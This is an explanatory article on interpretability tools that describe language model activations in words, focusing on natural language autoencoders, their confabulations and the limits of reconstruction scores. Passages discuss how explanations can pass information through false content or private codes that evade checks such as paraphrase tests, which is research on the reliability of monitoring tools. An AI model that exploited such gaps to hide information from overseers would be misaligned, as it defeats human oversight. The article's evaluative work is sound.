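# The limits of explaining a language model's internal states in words

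## What does it mean to explain an internal state in words?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it carries out a very large number of arithmetic operations, and the intermediate results are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those numbers stand for and how they lead to the output. It used to produce mostly technical results, such as accuracy scores, plots and diagrams of connected components. More recently, several groups have built tools that produce ordinary language meant to describe some state or part of the model. A verbal explanation is a text of this kind, and it may be a single word, a phrase or several paragraphs.

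When a model is asked to explain its own decision, its reply is only more predicted text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an explanation is often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision. The tools therefore start from the numbers that make up the internal state, even though asking the model looks easier.

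### From a prompt to activations

Li and colleagues illustrate one of their experiments with the prompt "Paris is the capital of". The software first splits the text into tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each of the five words can count as one token. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers.

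These vectors pass in turn through this model's 32 layers. Each layer uses the vector at each position in the text to compute a result, then adds that result to the vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and all the layers use it to store and retrieve information. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to later ones, so that something computed at "Paris" can reach the position of "of". Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which uses thousands of simple units called neurons to transform the vector at each position separately.

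At the start, the vector at "of" holds little more than the identity of the word "of". After the last layer, a multiplication by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, turns the vector at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a competent model gives "France" a high score. Information about France must therefore have entered the residual stream at that position somewhere in between, although the word appears nowhere in the prompt. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Five tokens in Llama-3.1-8B produce 160 activations, or about 655,000 numbers. (Researchers also speak of the activation of a single neuron, meaning how strongly it responds.)

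A single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, so researchers can't simply match each neuron to one property. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) summarises the usual explanation, called superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons and each concept corresponds to a combination of many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or sometimes low-dimensional shapes such as circles, that stand for some property. A direction, like an activation, is a list of 4,096 numbers. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply an activation h by the direction v entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a single number written ⟨h, v⟩. If this number is high for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and low for most other tokens,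 "city names" is a reasonable label for the feature.

Researchers often use probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read one chosen quantity from activations. To look for the continent of a city, for example, a researcher would run the language model on many sentences about cities, save the activations, label each with the right continent and fit a simple classifier. The researcher has to know in advance what to look for. An SAE needs no labels. It learns a large set of features from the activations alone and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, plus an error term for whatever they fail to reproduce. The SAEs that Li and colleagues use have about 131,000 features for each layer, 32 times the length of the activation vector. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what each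 one responds to.

### Content, use and procedure

Suppose a tool takes the activation at "of" from a layer halfway through the model and returns the sentence "the answer is France". A reader could interpret that sentence in at least three ways, each requiring different evidence.

The explanation may be a claim about content, namely that the activation contains information that picks out France. A probe that reads the right country from activations on many similar prompts would support this claim. This is the weakest reading, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Between 2016 and 2019, many studies used probes to catalogue what model activations contain, from syntactic categories to sentence length. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) look back on these findings and caution that researchers still need to consider what they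 can conclude from the mere presence of information.

A claim about use adds that the model draws on this information to produce its output. Testing it requires an intervention. In activation patching, the researcher runs a second prompt, "Rome is the capital of", saves one of its activations and puts it in place of the corresponding activation in the Paris run. If the output changes from "France" to "Italy", it depended on something in the replaced activation. That may not be what the explanation named, because patching replaces everything in the activation at once. More targeted interventions can help narrow this down. A swap replaces one concept's part of an activation with another's and leaves the rest unchanged. In an ablation, the researcher removes a part and observes what the model can no longer do.

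Neither of these establishes the procedure by which the model got from "Paris" and "capital" to "France". An attention head may have brought the city to the last position, where a later layer retrieved the country. Or an early layer may have already retrieved the country at the position of "Paris", and attention only moved it. Both routes could leave the same information at "of", so an accurate description of that one activation would fit either of them. Telling them apart requires examining several layers and positions together and working out a circuit, a set of connected components that jointly carry out the task. Researchers have described some circuits by hand, but Feldhus and Kopf list the fully automatic description of arbitrary circuits in natural language as an open challenge.

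The same gap exists for individual neurons, where a description can be correct about what activates a neuron but leave out the neuron's effects. OpenAI gave an example when it published automatic neuron descriptions in 2023. A neuron might be correctly described as responding to full stops, but its effect could be to make a capital letter more likely in the next word or to advance a count of sentences.

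In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) state that their method reads out what an activation encodes at one point, but does not currently reveal the geometry of the representation, how representations combine across layers, or the algorithm the model implements. These limits matter particularly for arithmetic, where someone reading an explanation probably wants to know how the model got the sum.

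Li and colleagues divide the questions slightly differently. Besides asking what features represent and what effect internal components have, they ask which input words mattered, and they test this by deleting words and rerunning the model. This question is also useful, but it concerns the relation between input and output, and one can answer it without examining any activations.

### Methods that produce text

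The oldest current approach describes components from examples. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, a much older model. The explaining model receives the passages on which a neuron responds most strongly and returns a short phrase, such as "legal clauses". Later researchers applied the same method to SAE features. In the most common check, simulation, another language model sees only the phrase and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond at each token. The description's score depends on the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Feldhus and Kopf observe that a high score may partly reflect the simulating model's skill at guessing patterns. Their survey also covers other checks, including whether the component responds to new texts that match the description and ignores distractors, and whether people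 find the description correct. They consider interventions the most rigorous, for instance raising a feature artificially and observing whether the output changes in the way the description implies. All these descriptions concern a component's behaviour over many texts, so to explain the single activation at "of", one has to list the features active there and read their labels together.

Vocabulary readouts take a single activation and return a ranked list of tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. This assumes that directions mean the same thing throughout the model, which is reasonable near the end but much less so early on. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's eventual output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace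 in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduces a third variant, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation would shift the scores of tokens at the current position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The top entries are therefore words that the activation disposes the model to say at some point, possibly well after the next token. For the Paris prompt, a researcher would look for "France", or perhaps "country", among the top entries in the middle layers. The main check on the J-lens is the swap, in which the researcher replaces the part of an activation that belongs to one word with the part that belongs to another and observes whether the output changes to match. Agreement with the final output would be poor evidence that the tuned lens reads intermediate steps correctly, because the lens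 is trained to produce that agreement.

A different group of methods lets the researcher ask questions. The input is one or more activations together with a question in plain language, and the output is an answer. Patchscopes, from 2024, does this without any training, by inserting an activation into a new prompt and letting the model continue. LatentQA, from the same year, trains a language model for the task on activations for which the right answer is known. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend the training to a much wider mixture of about a million examples. Some ask about instructions in a conversation ("What is the assistant's tone?"), some are yes-or-no classifications, and others require the decoder to predict the tokens just before or after the activations it received. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the decoder's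 second layer, the method adds the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling lets one decoder accept activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, without separate calibration.

Researchers can test such a decoder by asking it questions with known answers, preferably answers that the input text does not give away. The models Karvonen and colleagues use for this include some that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Ordinary text is harder to use because a decoder may reconstruct the words around an activation and answer from those words alone, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes as text inversion. For example, a decoder asked which country the activation at "of" concerns could recover "Paris is the capital of" and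 supply France from its own knowledge. The answer would be right, but it would not show that the model had already computed France by that layer.

Autoencoders with a text bottleneck explain an activation without being given a question about it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and produces an activation. Researchers measure how closely this activation matches the original and report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the method compares activations because nobody knows what a given activation really encodes, so there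 is no correct text to compare the explanation with. An explanation that permits a good reconstruction must carry information about the activation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require the explanation to be readable or true. They first train both models on text summaries, partly to keep the explanations in normal language.

### What the words might leave out

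All of these methods compress an activation of several thousand numbers into a phrase, a word list or a few paragraphs. The loss might be trivial, or it might include the part someone most needs. Some internal states may be impossible to put into words. OpenAI suspected in 2023 that some neurons behave in ways too complex to describe succinctly, or represent concepts people have no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot express it in language, though they call this concern speculative.

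Language can state an exact number, such as 491, so a vague or wrong number in an explanation cannot be due to a lack of words. The activation may hold only an approximate value or spread the exact value over several features, or the tool that produces the explanation may fail to recover a value that is there.

Another question is how much an explanation leaves out. Some methods, such as SAEs and NLAs, have a reconstruction error, which measures how much of an activation the explanation fails to reproduce. But an explanation could reproduce an activation almost perfectly without revealing any of the steps that produced it, so this error does not measure how much of the procedure is still unknown.

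## How do natural language autoencoders work, and does a good score mean a true explanation?

Explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can be scored by how closely the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the text, a check that most verbal explanations lack. A high score would be reassuring if false explanations could not also get one, and several groups have tested this since Anthropic published the method in May 2026.

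### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from three copies of one language model. One copy, the target model, supplies the activations, and its weights never change. Researchers run it on a large collection of texts and save the activation h at one layer. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their main tests, this layer is two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1, which keeps training stable but also means that an explanation doesn't have to include the original vector's length.

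The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model. Its prompt contains one placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. The software replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same activation can produce different explanations.

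The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that ends at the chosen layer. It reads the explanation inside a short fixed prompt. A final learned step then multiplies its activation at the last token by a matrix and adds an offset to produce ĥ, the reconstructed activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this step is necessary because the reconstructor reads a description while the target reads the original text, so their activations lie in different regions of the same space.

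The verbalizer initially produces nonsense because it has never received an activation from a deep layer in place of a word. The developers therefore start with supervised training on another model's guesses. They cut texts off at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. Claude receives only the text, not the activation. They instruct it to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point and to describe the very end of the text in the final item. The verbalizer is then trained to produce Claude's guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

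Reinforcement learning follows, and from here on nobody supplies a model answer. The verbalizer writes several explanations z for each activation, and the reconstructor turns each of them into a vector ĥ. The closer ĥ is to h, the higher the reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write texts like those that worked best. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression. Both updates reduce the same quantity, the squared distance averaged over activations and explanations:

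L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

A further term, the KL penalty, discourages the verbalizer from drifting from how it wrote after the supervised stage. It is the only term that favours readable English. In early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

### What the score measures

With h̄ for the average activation, the formula for the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is:

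FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

For example, if the average activation gave a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. The formula compares only vectors, so the text affects the score only through the vector the reconstructor produces from it.

The supervised stage typically yields an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by about the same factor. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, training for a day and a half on 16 graphics processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 followed similar curves, while the score for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA stayed below both.

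The developers tested whether the text also becomes more informative during training. They chose five settings in which they could anticipate what an activation contains, and checked whether this could be recovered from the explanation alone. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. It had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, although the target models differ too much for a direct comparison.

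An outside group has since confirmed that the explanations contain real information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and three more trained with the same recipe. Each explanation went to a language model that was not used in the training and could not see the original text. This judge answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and similar properties, and picked its true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge, which could see the text up to the activation's position, split the explanation into claims and marked those that the text contradicted or did not support.

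| Released NLA for | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked from ten | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A judge might often find the right continuation from the topic alone, so Lek and colleagues also compared pairs of similar texts that differ in the answer to one question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probable the correct answer became when the judge was given the matching explanation rather than the other text's explanation. This advantage grew during training, from roughly 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 on a logarithmic scale. The explanations therefore conveyed more than the topic, even though most of their individual claims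 had no support in the text.

### Invented details

An NLA's explanation sometimes includes details that were not in the text, which researchers call confabulations. In Anthropic's example of a rhyming couplet, the prompt contained only the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", but the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as if it came from the prompt. In another case, the text concerned Korean historical records, and the explanation named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not include. Confabulations are often related to the text's subject, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often correct than claims about specifics such as names and quotations.

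The developers had some reason to expect training to reduce the rate of false claims. When they deleted single claims from explanations of Opus activations, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their measurements, and Lek and colleagues found a rise in their three new NLAs. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. Over the course of training, its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. These results show that a rising FVE is no sign that the claims are becoming more accurate. They don't prove that better reconstruction requires more invented claims, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

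Some claims marked as unsupported could still describe the activation correctly. If a model has already retrieved "France" after reading "Paris is the capital of", an explanation that mentions France goes beyond the text but may be right about the model. Lek and colleagues say their measure concerns whether the text supports a claim, not the model's internal computation. The white jacket is harder to defend this way because the explanation presented it as a quotation.

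### An autoencoder that started from false statements

The verbalizer first learns to write from Claude's guesses, so its explanations might depend on how good those guesses were. Independent researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and Lek and colleagues cite the test as earlier work on the effect of the starting point. The researchers used Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, then changed only the guesses. Their control, an NLA with ordinary guesses, reached an FVE of about 0.70.

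In a mild variant, they added the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Praise of Carthage woven into the descriptions did not last much longer, appearing in only 0.6% of explanations after 200 steps. This test limited explanations to 150 tokens, so remarks about Carthage left fewer tokens for describing the activation to the reconstructor.

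False statements that vary with the text were much more durable. The researchers asked Claude to identify the relevant features and then write something related to them but entirely untrue. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Not everything it wrote was false, and it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. After the supervised stage, the reconstructor had an FVE of 0.33 from these statements and 0.61 from ordinary guesses. After reinforcement learning, the NLA that started with false statements reached 0.68, almost as high as the control.

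The researchers then checked whether training had made the false statements true. They collected explanations for 1,000 new texts, and Claude Opus 4.8 split them into claims and rated each from 0 to 1, with generous credit for partly correct ones. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, because nobody could check it against the model's computation. The NLA that began with false statements improved from 0.08% plausible to 0.7%, while the control fell from 21% to 7.6%. The two NLAs had nearly equal scores, but the control's claims were true about ten times as often.

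A later, quicker experiment first trained the verbalizer to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the text instead of Claude's guesses. Given exactly those tokens, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81. But the verbalizer was poor at recovering them, and the full round trip scored only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA at the same stage. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.67, which the experimenter judged indistinguishable from the ordinary NLA's. By then the verbalizer was writing imitations of the original text. For a passage by Aristophanes on what people learn from their enemies, it wrote about friendship in a similar antique tone and ended with the original's closing phrase. The experimenter had little confidence in the exact figures, but three very different kinds of text had now produced almost the same FVE.

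### How false text can carry information

Imagine a verbalizer that writes "a passage about dogs" whenever the target is reading a recipe, and "a passage about sailing" whenever it is reading a contract. Every explanation is false, but a reconstructor that trains on these explanations will learn to respond to "dogs" with a typical recipe activation. More generally, let R be the reconstructor and let σ be any reversible rule that exchanges texts for other texts. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) in place of z, and the reconstructor undoes the exchange before it applies R, the error is exactly the same:

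‖h − R(σ⁻¹(σ(z)))‖² = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The training objective therefore can't favour the true version over the false one. Three things tie the words to their ordinary meaning: the supervised stage, the KL penalty, and whatever the two models have already learned about language. The first two depend on Claude's guesses. If those guesses are false, the penalty presumably helps keep the explanations false.

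Actual NLAs probably don't need a complete code, because a few accurate words can account for much of the reconstruction. In earlier tests, deleting the last snippet of an explanation, which describes the end of the text, ruined reconstruction, while deleting the others had hardly any effect. An NLA that the Qwen test's researchers trained on the last snippet alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

False details can also help reconstruction if they resemble the true ones. One source text in Lek and colleagues' study gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's explanation gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they indicate that the text is stating someone's real name, and "Ellzell" shares its last four letters with "Grizzell". A reconstructor could use both clues. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting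 a false but relevant claim harmed reconstruction in the Opus NLA more than deleting an unrelated one.

To test for hidden codes, the developers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words. But a false statement makes the same false claim in French, so the test cannot detect information carried by false content. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with both the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and an independent one. Comparing the two scores can expose a private code, unless the independent reconstructor has learned the same code from the same verbalizer's texts. For ordinary NLAs, the success of Lek and colleagues' outside judge already shows that a reader without such training can extract much of the information.

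If the objective doesn't depend on whether the words are true, it should be possible to make the explanations more accurate without making reconstruction much worse. A short forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports that adding a reward for factual accuracy made the explanations for Qwen 3.6-27B more truthful while keeping the information needed for reconstruction. This is only a promising sign, because the reward only checked for exact matches with the source and the result comes from one model.

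Lek and colleagues also identified the opposite fault, in which a true statement earns no reward. Suppose activations can point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the verbalizer truthfully writes "horizontal". The reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1. Left and right cancel each other out, so its expected squared error is 2 whatever it returns, the same as with no explanation at all. In general, the lowest achievable error after explanation z is

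2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that could have produced z. Information that leaves this average unchanged does not improve the best possible score.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" is now useful because it rules out vertical directions that the noisy copy leaves possible. On the same three models, the share of unsupported claims was lower than with the standard recipe, at 71.9% instead of 83.7% for Qwen, 60.8% instead of 77.8% for Gemma, and 72.8% instead of 81.3% for Apertus. The explanations remained about as useful to the judge overall. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues do not expect a richer reconstruction reward to guarantee accuracy.

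The test with false statements was small and does not show how a frontier NLA behaves. It used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a fifth of the usual documents, and it began with deliberately false statements, which nobody would normally do. Nobody has repeated it on a larger model, where reinforcement learning might correct more of the errors. The Opus NLA appears to be much more truthful, with 64% of its claims about themes correct, 28% about named entities and 24% about details, although a different model judged them. Its FVE, 0.61, was lower than the Qwen control's. Still, the Qwen result shows that a reader cannot tell from a high FVE alone whether an NLA's claims are true.

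### Evidence from edited explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence for their explanations that doesn't depend on FVE. Opus tends to complete the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to that activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time.

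In a second experiment, the prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The developers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation, an edit that did not contain the desired answer, and steered the model in the same way as before. It then gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the situation, but add that the behaviour is brittle and doesn't appear to replicate through the public interface.

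Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the output but dispute that it must be a belief. The added vector contains whatever the developers wrote into the explanation, and the model could be reacting as if the prompt had announced a penalty for even numbers. The output would change in the same way if the state were a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. More generally, they object that a text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without correctly describing what that activation does.

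In the rabbit experiment, the developers edited the explanation that mentioned the white jacket. They left that phrase in both versions, and the steering still worked. This kind of intervention tests only the words that someone changes. The result supports the claim that the activation had something to do with a rabbit, but it doesn't test the rest of the explanation.

### The target's state or its input?

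An NLA's verbalizer could also be doing text inversion, in which a decoder recovers the input and then relies on its own knowledge. Its explanation might then be correct but reveal nothing about the target model that a reader couldn't work out from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information privileged if it can be accessed through a model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting. They tested two methods that answer questions about activations, Patchscopes and a decoder trained with LatentQA, on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B.

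They first used questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has. A copy of the model that saw only the input text and the question did as well as the decoders that received activations. For Llama, it averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder and above Patchscopes at 38%. They then trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations of one layer, and had a language model answer from the recovered text. This method matched the LatentQA decoder on most questions, scoring 82% on currencies to the decoder's 79%, but did worse on some, such as which position an athlete plays. Good results on these questions therefore can't show that a decoder has read the target model's own knowledge.

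A harder test used facts found only in the target's training data. The researchers trained the target on biographies of invented people, which gave details such as their country and favourite food. When the details matched the associations of each person's name, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With entirely fictional names and details, both decoders scored zero on every question. When the researchers instead trained the decoder's model, but not the target, on the fictional facts, the LatentQA decoder gave "correct" answers in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question.

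The zeros could also mean that the details were hard to find in the activations. In an extended version of the test with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reversed experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the facts could only have come from the decoder's side.

These experiments did not include NLAs, but a modified form of the objection applies to them. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two have mostly the same knowledge, and it is difficult to tell whose knowledge an explanation reflects. FVE doesn't help, because the reconstructor consists of the target's own early layers and can recompute much of the activation if it receives the input text, as the score of 0.81 from quoted tokens shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that a verbalizer might add inferences of its own, and they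 observe that explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. Complete copying is impossible in their setup because the explanations are shorter than the texts. They also speculate that a verbalizer with access to only one activation is less able to draw further conclusions than a model that can reread the whole conversation. Their five tests of informativeness can't settle the matter because, as they say, a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of them.

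In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) explicitly use the input text as an intermediate step. Their system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about that text. Across six types of text, the system recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the best competing method. Users can inspect the reconstructed text and catch errors in it. By design, the answers describe what the model was reading, so they include the model's interpretation of the text only if that interpretation somehow enters the reconstruction.

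### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirming findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. The developers also give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because they found that recurring claims were more often true. The evidence supports this advice for claims about the input. Themes are more reliable than details in the developers' data, and the outside judge in Lek and colleagues' study could answer most questions correctly from explanations full of errors. The advice is less useful when the reader needs a specific detail, such as an exact number. Recurring claims can also be wrong, since one verbalizer reading similar activations may well make the same mistake several times.

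The developers tested accuracy only on claims about the input text, so they have no comparable figures for claims about the model's reasoning. Those claims need other evidence. For example, when an early version of Opus answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The developers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This discovery made the explanation credible, which neither the FVE nor the explanation's wording could have done.

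## Why might an internal state have no short description in words?

Even an NLA that never made a false claim would have to describe an activation in fewer than 500 tokens, and most other tools return only a phrase or a list of words. This may not always be enough. An activation may hold more information than the text can carry. It may take graded values where language has only categories, or stand for a concept that people have never named. A list of words can also leave out how the concepts in it relate to each other.

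### How much information a text can carry

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different texts of n tokens, so a text of that length carries at most n · log₂(V) bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the test with false statements, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17.2 bits and a 500-token text at most 8,600.

How many bits an activation requires depends on how exact the copy must be. Rate–distortion theory, a part of information theory, gives the minimum for a given error. The calculation is simplest for an isotropic Gaussian vector, whose entries all follow a bell curve with the same spread and vary independently of each other. If the vector has d entries, reaching an FVE of F takes at least

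(d / 2) · log₂(1 / (1 − F)) bits.

Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries. If they were isotropic Gaussian vectors, describing one with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 would require (3584 / 2) · log₂(1 / 0.3), or about 3,110 bits. A token carries at most 17.2 bits, so the description would need at least 181 tokens. Each halving of the error would require another 1,792 bits, or about 104 tokens, and an FVE of 0.99 would require almost 700 tokens. A one-word label would explain less than 1% of the variance. These limits hold for every possible code, including codes that no person could read, so better wording can't overcome them.

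Fluent English carries far fewer than 17.2 bits per token. That figure assumes that every token is equally likely at every point, and text generated that way would be gibberish. A token with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a token that the reader could have predicted with 50% confidence carries one bit. If readable text averaged 4 bits per token, a figure chosen only for illustration, 3,110 bits would take about 780 tokens.

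Real activations need fewer bits than this example suggests. The NLA that outside researchers trained on the last snippet alone reached an FVE of 0.67 on Qwen2.5-7B. An isotropic vector would need at least 167 tokens to reach that FVE, even if every token carried as many bits as it could. A snippet is probably much shorter, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for four or five items totaling no more than 150 to 200 words.

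The difference arises because the entries of a real activation are correlated. If two entries always rise and fall together, one number describes both. More generally, activations vary a great deal along some directions and very little along others, and an efficient code uses most of its bits for the directions with large variance. A direction with variance λ receives

½ · log₂(λ / θ) bits

if λ is greater than a threshold θ, and none otherwise. The threshold depends on how much error is acceptable. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 3,484 share the remaining 10%. An FVE of 0.7 then requires only about 109 bits, which would fit into seven tokens at full capacity or 28 tokens at 4 bits each. An FVE of 0.99 would still require about 6,440 bits, because the code could no longer ignore the small directions.

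A short text may therefore approximate a real activation fairly well, but it cannot reproduce it almost exactly. Length does matter for actual NLAs, since the FVE fell much further when the developers compressed explanations to two or three sentences than when they paraphrased them.

Readers rarely need a nearly exact copy of an activation, though. Picking one country out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, so one word is enough to say that the activation at "of" contains France. But variance is a poor guide to importance. The model's answer may depend on a direction with very little variance, and mentioning that direction would barely improve the score of a verbalizer trained to maximize the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

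### Graded values and curved shapes

Many quantities vary by degrees, but words usually sort them into categories. If a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle, describing that point only as "morning" or "evening" would lose its exact position. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension.

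A feature with more than one dimension is called irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. So would a set of dog breeds with one axis for each breed, because only one breed is present at a time. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows down the other, and most points need both.

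To find irreducible features, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting points. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, in order. In Mistral 7B, the days and the months also formed circles.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to calculate. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. On similar prompts about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 143. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)) for day number a, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from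 a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly, so having the circles does not guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

A label such as "Monday" identifies a position on the circle but doesn't convey that the circle exists or that the model can calculate with it. The same would be true of a label for a position on the number helix, a proposed representation of numbers that combines a magnitude with several circles. Whether the day names capture all the content depends on whether the positions between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues found the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. But when they wrote "very early on Monday" or "very late on Monday", Mistral's activation moved slightly towards Sunday or Tuesday respectively, which suggested a continuous scale of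 time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, retested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days lie 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle, along a direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model did represent the time of day, but not as a position between two days on the circle.

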